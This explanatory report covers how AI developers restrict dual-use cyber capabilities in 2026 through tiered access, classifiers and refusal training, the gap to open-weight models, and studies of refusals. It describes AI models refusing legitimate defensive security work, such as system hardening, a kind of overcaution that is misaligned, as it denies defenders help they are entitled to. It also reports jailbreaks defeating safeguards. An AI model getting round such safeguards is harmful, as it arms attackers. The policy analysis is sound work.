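# Access tiers and disclosure for dual-use AI security capabilities

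## Why AI security tools serve both attackers and defenders

An AI model that can find flaws in a program helps both the people who maintain it and anyone who wants to break into it. Security specialists call such an ability dual-use. Testing tools have always been dual-use, but this became a pressing problem for AI developers in 2026, when the strongest general-purpose models grew so good at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks that the developers began to withhold part of the ability from the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now each offer restricted models to everybody and less restricted ones to security professionals they have vetted.

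### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Suppose that a small open-source program, whose code anyone may read and copy, lets clinics take bookings online. Its maintainer, the person responsible for it, is a volunteer who works on it at weekends. One page doesn't check whether visitors have the right to see the records they ask for. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that someone could use to break its security. Nobody has noticed it yet.

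A security engineer at a hospital might give an AI model the public source code of software the hospital uses and ask for weaknesses. A thief who wants patient records can do the same with the same files. Both want the model to find flaws, though the engineer wants all of them and the thief may need only one good one. Current models are very good at this. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used a model called GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser. They found these even though specialists have inspected and hardened Firefox's code for years.

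The engineer now has to find out whether the flaw is real and whether it matters, since many findings turn out not to be useful. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* noted in April that some security experts argue many of the vulnerabilities AI tools identify are neither new nor easy to exploit. The most convincing test is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that makes use of the vulnerability. If the engineer can use the flaw to open a dummy patient's record on a test copy of the program, it is real and it matters. Red teams, people authorised to attack a system to test its defences, exploit flaws like this professionally.

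Attackers want the same working exploits that defenders do. Shao reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and that 588 of those vulnerabilities were previously unknown. Such an exploit shows a kernel developer that the flaw is serious, but an attacker with an ordinary account on the machine could use it to take full control.

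Once she has her proof, the engineer reports the flaw to the maintainer, a step the thief has no reason to take. She wants the model to help her explain what is wrong, how serious it is and how to reproduce it. She sends the report privately because the thief could use it too. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it and publishing details later, on agreed terms. Writing the report is a skill of its own. One internal OpenAI test gave points for finding severe flaws, proving them and reporting them well. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was built on. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) attributes the lower score to the specialised model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

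The maintainer then needs a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A model can draft one and check that bookings still work afterwards. Publishing the patch also helps the thief, because it reveals that the older version is vulnerable. He can then try to attack clinics before they update, and he may not need long. In Anthropic's testing, its Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of Microsoft Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

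The patch protects nobody until the clinics install it. The engineer wants help listing which of her machines still run the old version, updating them and confirming that the update worked. The thief also wants a list of unpatched machines, but ones that belong to other people. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* calls patching the bigger bottleneck, now that models have made discovery so much faster. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that partners in Project Glasswing, its scheme for giving its strongest security model to selected organisations, had uncovered many vulnerabilities, but that cyber risk had not yet fallen far enough.

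OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. OpenAI's researchers validated the findings and reported them privately, and Google issued a fix.

So the engineer and the thief want almost identical help with finding a flaw and proving it is real, but much less similar help with reporting and patching it. A developer could therefore offer everyone help with reports and patches at fairly low risk. That help alone is of limited use to defenders, because someone has to find and prove the flaw before reporting it.

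### Four places to restrict a model

A safeguard is any measure that limits misuse of a model. To limit misuse in security work, a developer can change the training data, adjust how readily the model refuses requests, screen the model's traffic with a separate system, or restrict who may use it.

A developer can leave some material, such as collections of exploits, out of a model's training data, the text and code from which it learns. But finding flaws depends heavily on understanding code, which is what most customers pay for. OpenAI observed in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that steady gains in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software over many steps by itself, have direct implications for cybersecurity. Leaving material out also limits what the model can do for defenders as well as attackers. Developers can also do the opposite, as OpenAI does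 by giving its Cyber models extra training in specialised security tasks.

Refusal training comes later, when the developer teaches the model how to respond to people. The model learns to decline certain requests, such as those explicitly asking for help stealing passwords. OpenAI began refusal training specifically for cybersecurity with GPT-5.2. The tendency to refuse is part of the model itself, so a developer who wants a more permissive version generally has to train one.

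A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic put classifiers around Claude Fable 5 when it launched the model in June 2026. Requests that the classifiers linked to cybersecurity went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user was notified. In tests where the classifiers blocked such requests outright, Anthropic found that Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade the safeguards. Real attackers will try to do so using jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

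Classifiers are practical because a developer can retune them without retraining the main model, or turn them off for chosen customers. They also make mistakes. A false positive is a legitimate request that a model refuses or a classifier blocks, and Anthropic expected some because it had tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be strict. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who used Fable 5 for spreadsheets or essays, so it gives little idea of how often security teams triggered them.

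Exempting a security team from a model's classifiers can change very little if the model itself is still trained to refuse. In August, OpenAI published figures on how many requests its models completed from a set of advanced security requests, the sort a red team might make. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with all its safeguards and 2.0% without the classifiers, which OpenAI removes for some approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. These requests came from the most sensitive end of security work, and the classifiers may well account for more of the blocking on everyday defensive tasks.

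The remaining option is to restrict who may use the model through access tiers, levels of permission that determine which models a verified user may use and which safeguards apply. The reasoning, as OpenAI put it in April, is that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. Access tiers only work while the model runs on machines that the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run it on their own computer, where the developer's classifiers and access rules don't apply. OpenAI expects capable models, including open-weight ones, to spread, and gave this as a reason to get its own models to defenders early.

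### What the wording of a request leaves out

Refusal training and classifiers both work mainly from text, and the text of a security request usually omits the facts that would show whether it is meant for defence or attack. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to responsible patching or to a break-in. The word "my" doesn't prove ownership, since anyone can type it, including an attacker who pastes in open-source code that thousands of organisations run.

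Authority is even harder to judge from a prompt. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to try to break into its systems, gets her authority from an agreement with the owner that covers certain systems for a certain time. If she types the same prompt a week after the agreement expires, or about a machine it does not cover, she does not have permission, even though the wording is the same. OpenAI's rules for its approved users forbid dual-use activity with malicious intent, "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Nothing in a prompt can establish any of these, and a user who lacks permission can still claim to have it.

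Some requests are plainly malicious, and refusal training handles those reasonably well. A long series of requests can also reveal more than any one of them, and Anthropic keeps the traffic on its most capable models for 30 days partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. But for an ordinary single request about a piece of code, an AI developer who relies on wording alone has to choose between helping some attackers and turning away some legitimate engineers. OpenAI conceded in February that restrictions meant to prevent harm had historically hindered good-faith work for this reason. Better information has to come from outside the conversation, and checking users' identities is the obvious way to get it.

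### Releases and programmes in 2026

The main developers arrived at tiered access within about ten months.

- 5 February: OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that tied stronger security capabilities to identity and trust. It accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, then the company's most capable model for security work.
- April: Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and judged it too dangerous for wide release. About 40 organisations got it, by Axios' count. On 14 April OpenAI took a more open course, announcing that it would extend its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the most thoroughly verified.
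- 7 May: OpenAI put GPT-5.5-Cyber into limited preview, as it announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).
- 9 June: Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. They are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Before that, when it enlarged Project Glasswing, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for such a release. US export controls soon interrupted access to both models, and Anthropic later restored it.
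- 10 August: OpenAI divided its programme, by now called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red, and added GPT-5.6-Cyber.
- September: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability on its internal risk scale; Astra reached the next level, "Critical", and the public version did not come with all of its security abilities, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.
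- 6 October: Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, to which security teams can apply.
- 5 November: OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of approved customers.
- 9 November: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, again a single model under two names.

As of December 2026, members of the public who use Fable 5.2 get Anthropic's strongest model with its security abilities restricted. Most cyber requests that its safeguards flag still go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also restricts its cheaper models, probably because they are capable at security work too. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on the cybersecurity benchmark CyScenarioBench, while Opus 5.5, which it recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6% with its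 safeguards off. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work.

OpenAI's current public models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, have standard safeguards, which OpenAI relaxes only for organisations in the Red tier. Those organisations need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. Shao reports that Google, which had earlier promoted a cheap, lightweight model for scanning large codebases, has begun to offer vetted defenders its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails through its Fairwind Program.

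## Deciding whether defenders need less restricted models

Anthropic first gave its strongest security model only to defenders it had chosen, OpenAI preferred to admit any defender who could pass a check, and some security researchers think both companies restrict too much. The three camps mostly agree on what the models can do, but disagree about how quickly attackers adopt AI, how quickly defenders fix the flaws it finds, and how soon anyone will be able to download an equally capable model.

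### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many software flaws survive for years because few people have the skill to find and use them, and AI models can now outdo all but the most skilled of those people. One such model, Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic reasoned that attacks could become much more frequent and destructive if anyone could get such findings by paying for some computing time.

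Anthropic also believed that it couldn't yet release Mythos Preview while blocking only the harmful uses. It explained in June that safeguards for security work have to be both strong and precise, which is hard to achieve for a dual-use ability. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first and to withhold Mythos Preview from the public in the meantime.

The premise about skill has held up. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out a drawback of restricted access, which is that outsiders can't easily check a developer's claims about a model they can't use. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did test Mythos Preview, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability since the institute began testing.

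The premise about safeguards held for about two months, until Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public behind strict classifiers. Anthropic did this partly by accepting less precise classifiers. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. A security team that relies on the public version still lacks the abilities that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos.

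### Project Glasswing and the head start

Defenders would have gained nothing from the model if Anthropic had only restricted it. Anthropic gave some of them access because it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. When it made this forecast in June, it also warned that those companies could release their models without safeguards. Defenders with earlier access could find and fix flaws while attackers still lacked an equivalent model.

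Project Glasswing began on 7 April with eleven outside partners. Four were the technology giants Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, and three were the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were two security firms, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Most of them make software or hardware that many others depend on, so one repair can protect millions of machines. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, bringing the total to roughly 50. Axios' figure of about 40 seems to cover only these additional organisations. Partners could scan their own code and open-source code, and run penetration tests. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to publish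 what it learned within 90 days.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, bringing the scheme to about 200. Many came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements before getting access, presumably because an attacker who broke into a partner's systems could use the model too. In October Anthropic announced that existing members would move to the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program.

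Choosing partners by their reach uses a small number of places efficiently, but it leaves most defenders waiting. The hospital engineer looking for flaws in her booking software would probably not qualify, and she would benefit only after her suppliers fixed their products and she installed the fixes. Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

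The head start was also short. Around the end of August, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, put the open-weight model GLM-5.3 online. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), referring to GLM-5.3, wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside Anthropic's control. The first Glasswing partners therefore had a little under five months with Mythos Preview before attackers could download a similar model, and those who joined in June had less than three.

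The head start gave defenders plenty of time to find flaws, and the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by June. Repairing them takes much longer, because someone has to test each patch before it goes out. Ee and Kraprayoon cite CrowdStrike's faulty update, which disrupted airports around the world in 2024. A vendor that hurries a patch to beat attackers risks doing similar damage. So the head start probably helped most with software whose makers can update it centrally and quickly, and least with old equipment in places like hospitals.

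### Differential access

Anthropic's scheme closely resembles one that researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had sketched a year earlier. In 2025 Ee, Kraprayoon and their colleagues coined the term "differential access" for shaping who can use advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. They proposed three approaches, to suit different levels of risk:

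- **Promote access.** For lower-risk abilities, a developer releases the model openly or actively encourages defenders to use it, for example with early access or money.
- **Manage access.** For riskier abilities, verified defenders get more than the public does, and the most trusted get the most.
- **Deny by default.** For the riskiest abilities, such as those that would give a small criminal group the powers of a state, only a few defenders get access, under close supervision.

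To choose between them, a developer first rates the model on each kind of security work, from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's overall rating is its highest one, since an attacker will use whatever it does best. The developer then rates the defenders on how well they could use and secure the model, and on how much other people depend on them.

A large operating system maker is a strong candidate for a less restricted model because many people depend on its software and it has the security staff to use the model well. A hospital is harder to place. Many lives depend on it, but it may have only a handful of security staff, so giving it the strongest model might achieve little. It could benefit more from a supplier's product built on that model. A trusted operator could also run the model against the hospital's systems and share the findings, without the hospital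 ever holding the model.

Even a "deny by default" scheme gives some defenders access. The researchers worried about an "offensive overhang", in which states or thieves use powerful models before defenders have had a chance to prepare. A developer who follows this scheme therefore has to ask who would benefit from a model as well as who might misuse it. On this view, vetted defenders nearly always need a less restricted model than the public gets, but how many defenders to admit remains an open question.

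Ee and Kraprayoon now think developers have focused too much on managing access. The 2025 proposal included a small "rapid response force of keystone defenders" and named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as possible members. All three joined Glasswing. But many hospitals, utilities and ports have stayed reasonably safe only because human attackers were scarce and had better targets, and AI makes attacks cheap enough to reach them. These organisations need tools that fit their equipment and engineers to install them. Ee and Kraprayoon point to a US health research programme that is spending more than $40 million on automatic flaw detection and patching for hospitals, including digital replicas of hospital systems for testing the tools. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt likewise call Glasswing and OpenAI's programme important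 but limited in scope, and want the federal government to lead a larger effort.

The scheme requires a developer to judge which defenders matter. OpenAI wrote in April that it would be neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could automate and apply to anyone. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI nevertheless first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. The two companies therefore restricted their most permissive models in similar ways. They differed more in how they treated everyone else, since a lone researcher could verify her identity with OpenAI but had no obvious way into Glasswing.

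### Saxe's case for broad access

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, would go further than OpenAI. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that developers should make their best security abilities widely available in hosted models and rely on monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response to deal with attackers. He thinks a new ability favours neither side until somebody adopts it, and he expects defenders to adopt AI faster and use it better because there are far more of them, they have more computing hardware, and they control the software under attack. They are also losing, so they have a strong motive to change. A skilled team of attackers can already get into any organisation it likes with older techniques, so it has less reason to adopt AI.

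His point about control is good. A software company can run a model over new code before anyone outside the company has seen it. If enough companies do so, new programs should contain far fewer flaws for attackers to find. This does little for programs already in use, which is where a head start would help defenders.

Defenders' numbers help less than they seem to, because defenders don't pool their people or their hardware. The big technology companies' computers do nothing for a clinic that has no security staff. One attacker can try the same flaw on thousands of clinics, and each clinic has to fix it separately. Saxe writes that attackers get into most networks through exposed administration pages, logins with no second check of identity, out-of-date software with known flaws, and accounts with too many permissions. Security teams knew how to fix all of these long before 2026. Better models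 may make the work cheaper, but a lack of access to models didn't hold it up. On this point, Saxe's list fits Ee and Kraprayoon's argument better than his own.

His claim about skilled attackers doesn't quite address Anthropic's concern either. Anthropic was worried mainly about people without much skill becoming able to do what only experts could do before, and that risk is no smaller because experts already succeed.

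Saxe also expects attackers to avoid hosted models, because dedicated teams watch for and block misuse there. If he is right, opening those models to more defenders adds very little risk. But he cites threat intelligence from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft to show how attackers use AI, and at least some of it presumably comes from catching attackers on the companies' own hosted models. Nobody outside the companies can say how many others go unnoticed.

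All these positions depend on assumptions about speed, several of which their supporters leave unstated:

| Position | How fast attackers adopt AI | How fast defenders patch | How far behind open-weight models are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict until safeguards are ready (Anthropic's public models) | Quickly, once the ability is public | Too slowly to cope with a general release | Far enough for limits on hosted models to matter |
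| Give selected defenders a head start (Glasswing) | Quickly, once they have a comparable model | Fast enough to repair the most important software in time | Some months, which is long enough to be useful |
| Open access widely and monitor it (Saxe) | Slowly, because older methods still work | Faster than attackers can exploit flaws, given the best tools | A few months, which is too short for limits to achieve much |

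### How far behind open-weight models are

The last column is the easiest to measure. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer's classifiers and access rules no longer control how people use it, and AISI stresses that withdrawing the model later can't reverse this. Downloaded copies keep their refusal training, but users can often remove it easily. A refusal from a hosted model therefore stops a determined attacker only until a good enough open-weight model appears.

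Defenders have their own reasons to want open-weight models. A hospital can run one without sending its code to an outside company, and no supplier can take it away. Open-weight models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models could reliably solve, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $0.28 a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

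AISI measured the gap as the age difference between a new open-weight model and the closed model it matches. On 70 short tasks ranging from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On a longer exercise, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also judged GLM-5.2 similar on security work to Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it.

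In July the closed models still seemed to have a comfortable lead in the hardest work. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 real flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choice on the target, while the leading closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two best closed models. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks should be harder. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations than to missing knowledge.

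GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It still trailed those two at building exploits, but nearly matched the older Mythos Preview. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports 50 working exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. When Fasano and colleagues simulated attackers, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

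An ability that a developer withholds today will probably be available in a downloadable model in about six months, perhaps sooner. By then the closed models will have improved too. Anthropic released Mythos 5 before GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

Restrictions on hosted models may slow down developers who are trying to catch up. Developers often train a new model partly on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at exploits. If closed models refuse to write exploits, their answers contain none to learn from. This is plausible for K3, but Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments, which doesn't require another model's answers.

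In the joint test, the institutes switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full capabilities. The public can't do that, so an engineer without special approval has to compare a downloadable model with a hosted one that may refuse to help her prove a flaw exists. The downloadable model may already be the better choice for that job, even though the hosted one is more capable without its safeguards. If developers offer no exemption for defenders, she ends up with the same open-weight tool as an attacker and gets no benefit from the closed models' greater capability.

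This is a good reason to give vetted defenders less restricted models, even if Saxe is too optimistic about how quickly defenders adopt AI. It doesn't justify removing the limits for everyone, because while the gap lasts, safeguards on public models keep at least some attackers from using the most reliable exploit-building capabilities. As the gap shrinks, those safeguards achieve less, and delaying legitimate defenders does more harm.

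Saxe also makes a more drastic proposal, that American developers publish stronger open-weight models of their own. He admits that this would give attackers more capability to use unobserved, but he thinks it is more dangerous for democracies to let models under China's indirect control run commands on their servers. He may be right, though he doesn't estimate either danger. A developer can accept his case for wider hosted access without accepting his case for open weights.

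### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Chinese developers have begun to restrict their open-weight models too. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that these limits were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require registration for as long as they offer their most capable security models. Defenders can scan a lot of code in two weeks, but they can rarely get the repairs installed in that time.

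Moonshot tried a more lasting restriction with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October with the weights to follow by 4 November. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from both the text the model learned from and the exercises in which it practised tasks for a reward. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would extend the limits of cyber capability.

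To measure the effect, Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts and gave both the same in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
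| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The released model fails 19% of the tasks, twice the uncut version's 9.5%. It is still far better than K3 was, and Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the skill probably comes from general coding ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. On a test of AI coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

DeepSeek's model is the most important comparison for judging what Moonshot gave up, because it is also open-weight. K3.1 Pro would have beaten it on this test without the cuts, but scores below it with them. Moonshot therefore gave up a lead among open-weight models and kept its promise not to extend the capabilities that anyone can download. But an attacker who wants the stronger tool can download DeepSeek's model, so the cuts barely limit attackers until other developers do the same.

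Removing training material has one advantage over refusal training. Someone who downloads the model can train away its reluctance fairly easily, but has to teach it any skill it never learned. Saxe expects attackers to teach it those skills with extra training on attack material, and it is unclear how much of the missing 9.5 points they could recover. The cuts also affect defenders. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, but those organisations now get the weaker version and have no less restricted tier to apply for.

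Saxe doubts that anyone can stop such abilities from spreading, because that would require the United States and China to cooperate. Moonshot's decision and an export control proposal that China published in October suggest that some restraint is possible without a treaty. The proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. Neither the decision nor the proposal is close to a shared limit on open-weight models.

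### How attackers have used AI so far

Attackers seem to be adopting AI more slowly than they could. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out, and that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. Saxe made a similar observation in July. Attackers were using AI for reconnaissance, phishing, translation and coding help, which made familiar methods more efficient, but he saw no sudden change in what they could do. By then, AI that helps with deception had been available for years without transforming crime.

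This is evidence against predictions of an immediate crisis, but weaker evidence about the following year. An attacker who runs a model on their own machines leaves no record with the model's developer, and a victim who finds an exploit usually can't tell whether a model wrote it. A month is also a short time for a criminal group to build new tools, choose targets and get caught. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* still predicts that attackers will soon have models that can find unknown flaws, and recommends that organisations find and patch their own flaws first.

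Attackers have been slow so far, which supports Saxe's view that wider access would not bring immediate disaster. It also means that defenders' head start may last somewhat longer than the gap between models suggests, since attackers need time to put a downloaded model to use. But defenders can't count on that extra time, and they need months to prepare and install patches. A developer who waited for a confirmed wave of AI-built attacks before giving more defenders access would be too late to help with the first attacks.

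## Measuring how often safeguards block legitimate defence

If public models rarely refused legitimate security work, defenders would have little need for special access. Anthropic's average for all users of Fable 5 doesn't show how often models refuse such work, but several research groups have counted these refusals directly. Their results range from zero to more than 60% of safe requests, depending on the model, the task and the counting method.

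### A study of student defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a 2026 paper by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI, studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional red teams. The students have permission to defend those systems, so the researchers treated every refusal as a false positive. Each conversation consisted of one prompt and one answer, so the student could not explain or try again. The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

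The researchers used software to search the answers for phrases such as "I can't help". They meant to catch flat refusals, refusals softened with an explanation, and vague answers that avoided useful detail, and counted all three as refusals. By this measure, the models refused 291 prompts, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
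| With an attack-related word | 30.5% |
| Without one | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| Reworded to remove the claim of authorisation | 13.7% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The figure for system hardening is the oddest, because configuring a machine to give attackers fewer openings is about as defensive as a task can be. The eleven attack-related words included "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Defenders can't easily avoid such words, since someone cleaning up after a break-in has to name what the attacker left behind.

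Models refused more often when a request claimed authorisation, for example when a student wrote that she was on the defending team. The researchers suggest that the claim may mark a request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned to distrust it because attackers use the same claim in jailbreaks. If the distrust is learned, it is fairly reasonable, since a model cannot check the claim.

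Campbell and colleagues also tested whether particular words caused the refusals. They trained programs to predict from a prompt whether a model would refuse it, and scored each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A program given only whether the prompt contained attack-related words and claims of authorisation scored 0.572. One given an embedding, a list of numbers representing the prompt's overall meaning, scored 0.827. The refusals therefore seem to have depended on a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests, and avoiding the word "exploit" would probably not help a defender much.

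### How far to trust the student figures

All three models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them and changed how they block requests. The study has other weaknesses that matter to anyone repeating it on newer models.

Searching for phrases is a crude way to find refusals. One pattern matches any answer containing "potentially malicious", and another matches "could be used for". A helpful analysis of a suspicious file might well contain both. This probably inflates the measured refusal rate for malware analysis in particular, and some of the differences between tasks may come from the words used in the answers.

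To check the method, three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand. The software agreed with them on 80% of these answers, but it found refusals in 50% of the sample where they found 35%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. That doesn't quite follow. A random sample of all the answers would have contained about 24 that the software counted as refusals, and this one contained 100, so refusals must have been heavily over-represented. The agreement figures imply that about 35 of those 100 were false alarms and that the software missed about 5 refusals among the other 100. In the full set, answers that the software passed outnumber the rest by about seven to one, so the same rates of error would roughly cancel out:

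0.65 × 12.2% + 0.05 × 87.8% ≈ 12.3%

The overall rate may therefore be about right, partly by luck. The rates for single tasks could be wrong in either direction.

Some of the most striking results also rest on very few prompts. The overall refusal rate is just one percentage point above the rate for prompts without attack-related words, so prompts with such words must make up about 5% of the total, or roughly 120. Campbell and colleagues report that the models refused 50.0% of the prompts that contained both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation, compared with 28.7% of those with the word alone. By the same arithmetic, about ten prompts contained both, so the models refused about five of them.

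Most of the comparisons are observational. The prompts with and without attack-related words came from students who wanted different things, although the paper describes them as semantically equivalent. A student who writes "exploit" may be asking for something riskier. Students may also mention their authorisation mainly when they expect a request to sound bad.

The rewording test handles this better, because it removes the claim of authorisation and keeps the task. The refusal rate on those prompts fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a difference of about ten answers. But the researchers describe rewording prompts that a model had already refused, and models don't always give the same answer twice. Some of those prompts might have been answered on a second try without rewording, and sending the originals again would have shown how many.

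Campbell (2026), one of the researchers, called the 12.2% "outright refusal" in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for general readers, and said that vague answers would push the total higher, but the paper already includes vague answers in that figure. He adds that the models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way, though the effect disappeared once attack-related words appeared.

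The study is good evidence that safety training made models refuse legitimate defenders, but it is not a reliable measure of how often current models do so.

### Refusals by current models

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) published a much more careful measurement, *CyberDualEval*, in November. They gave ten models 430 known vulnerabilities and made three separate requests about each: to find and explain a flaw in the code, to produce a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to produce an exploit that would achieve something an attacker wants, such as access to private data.

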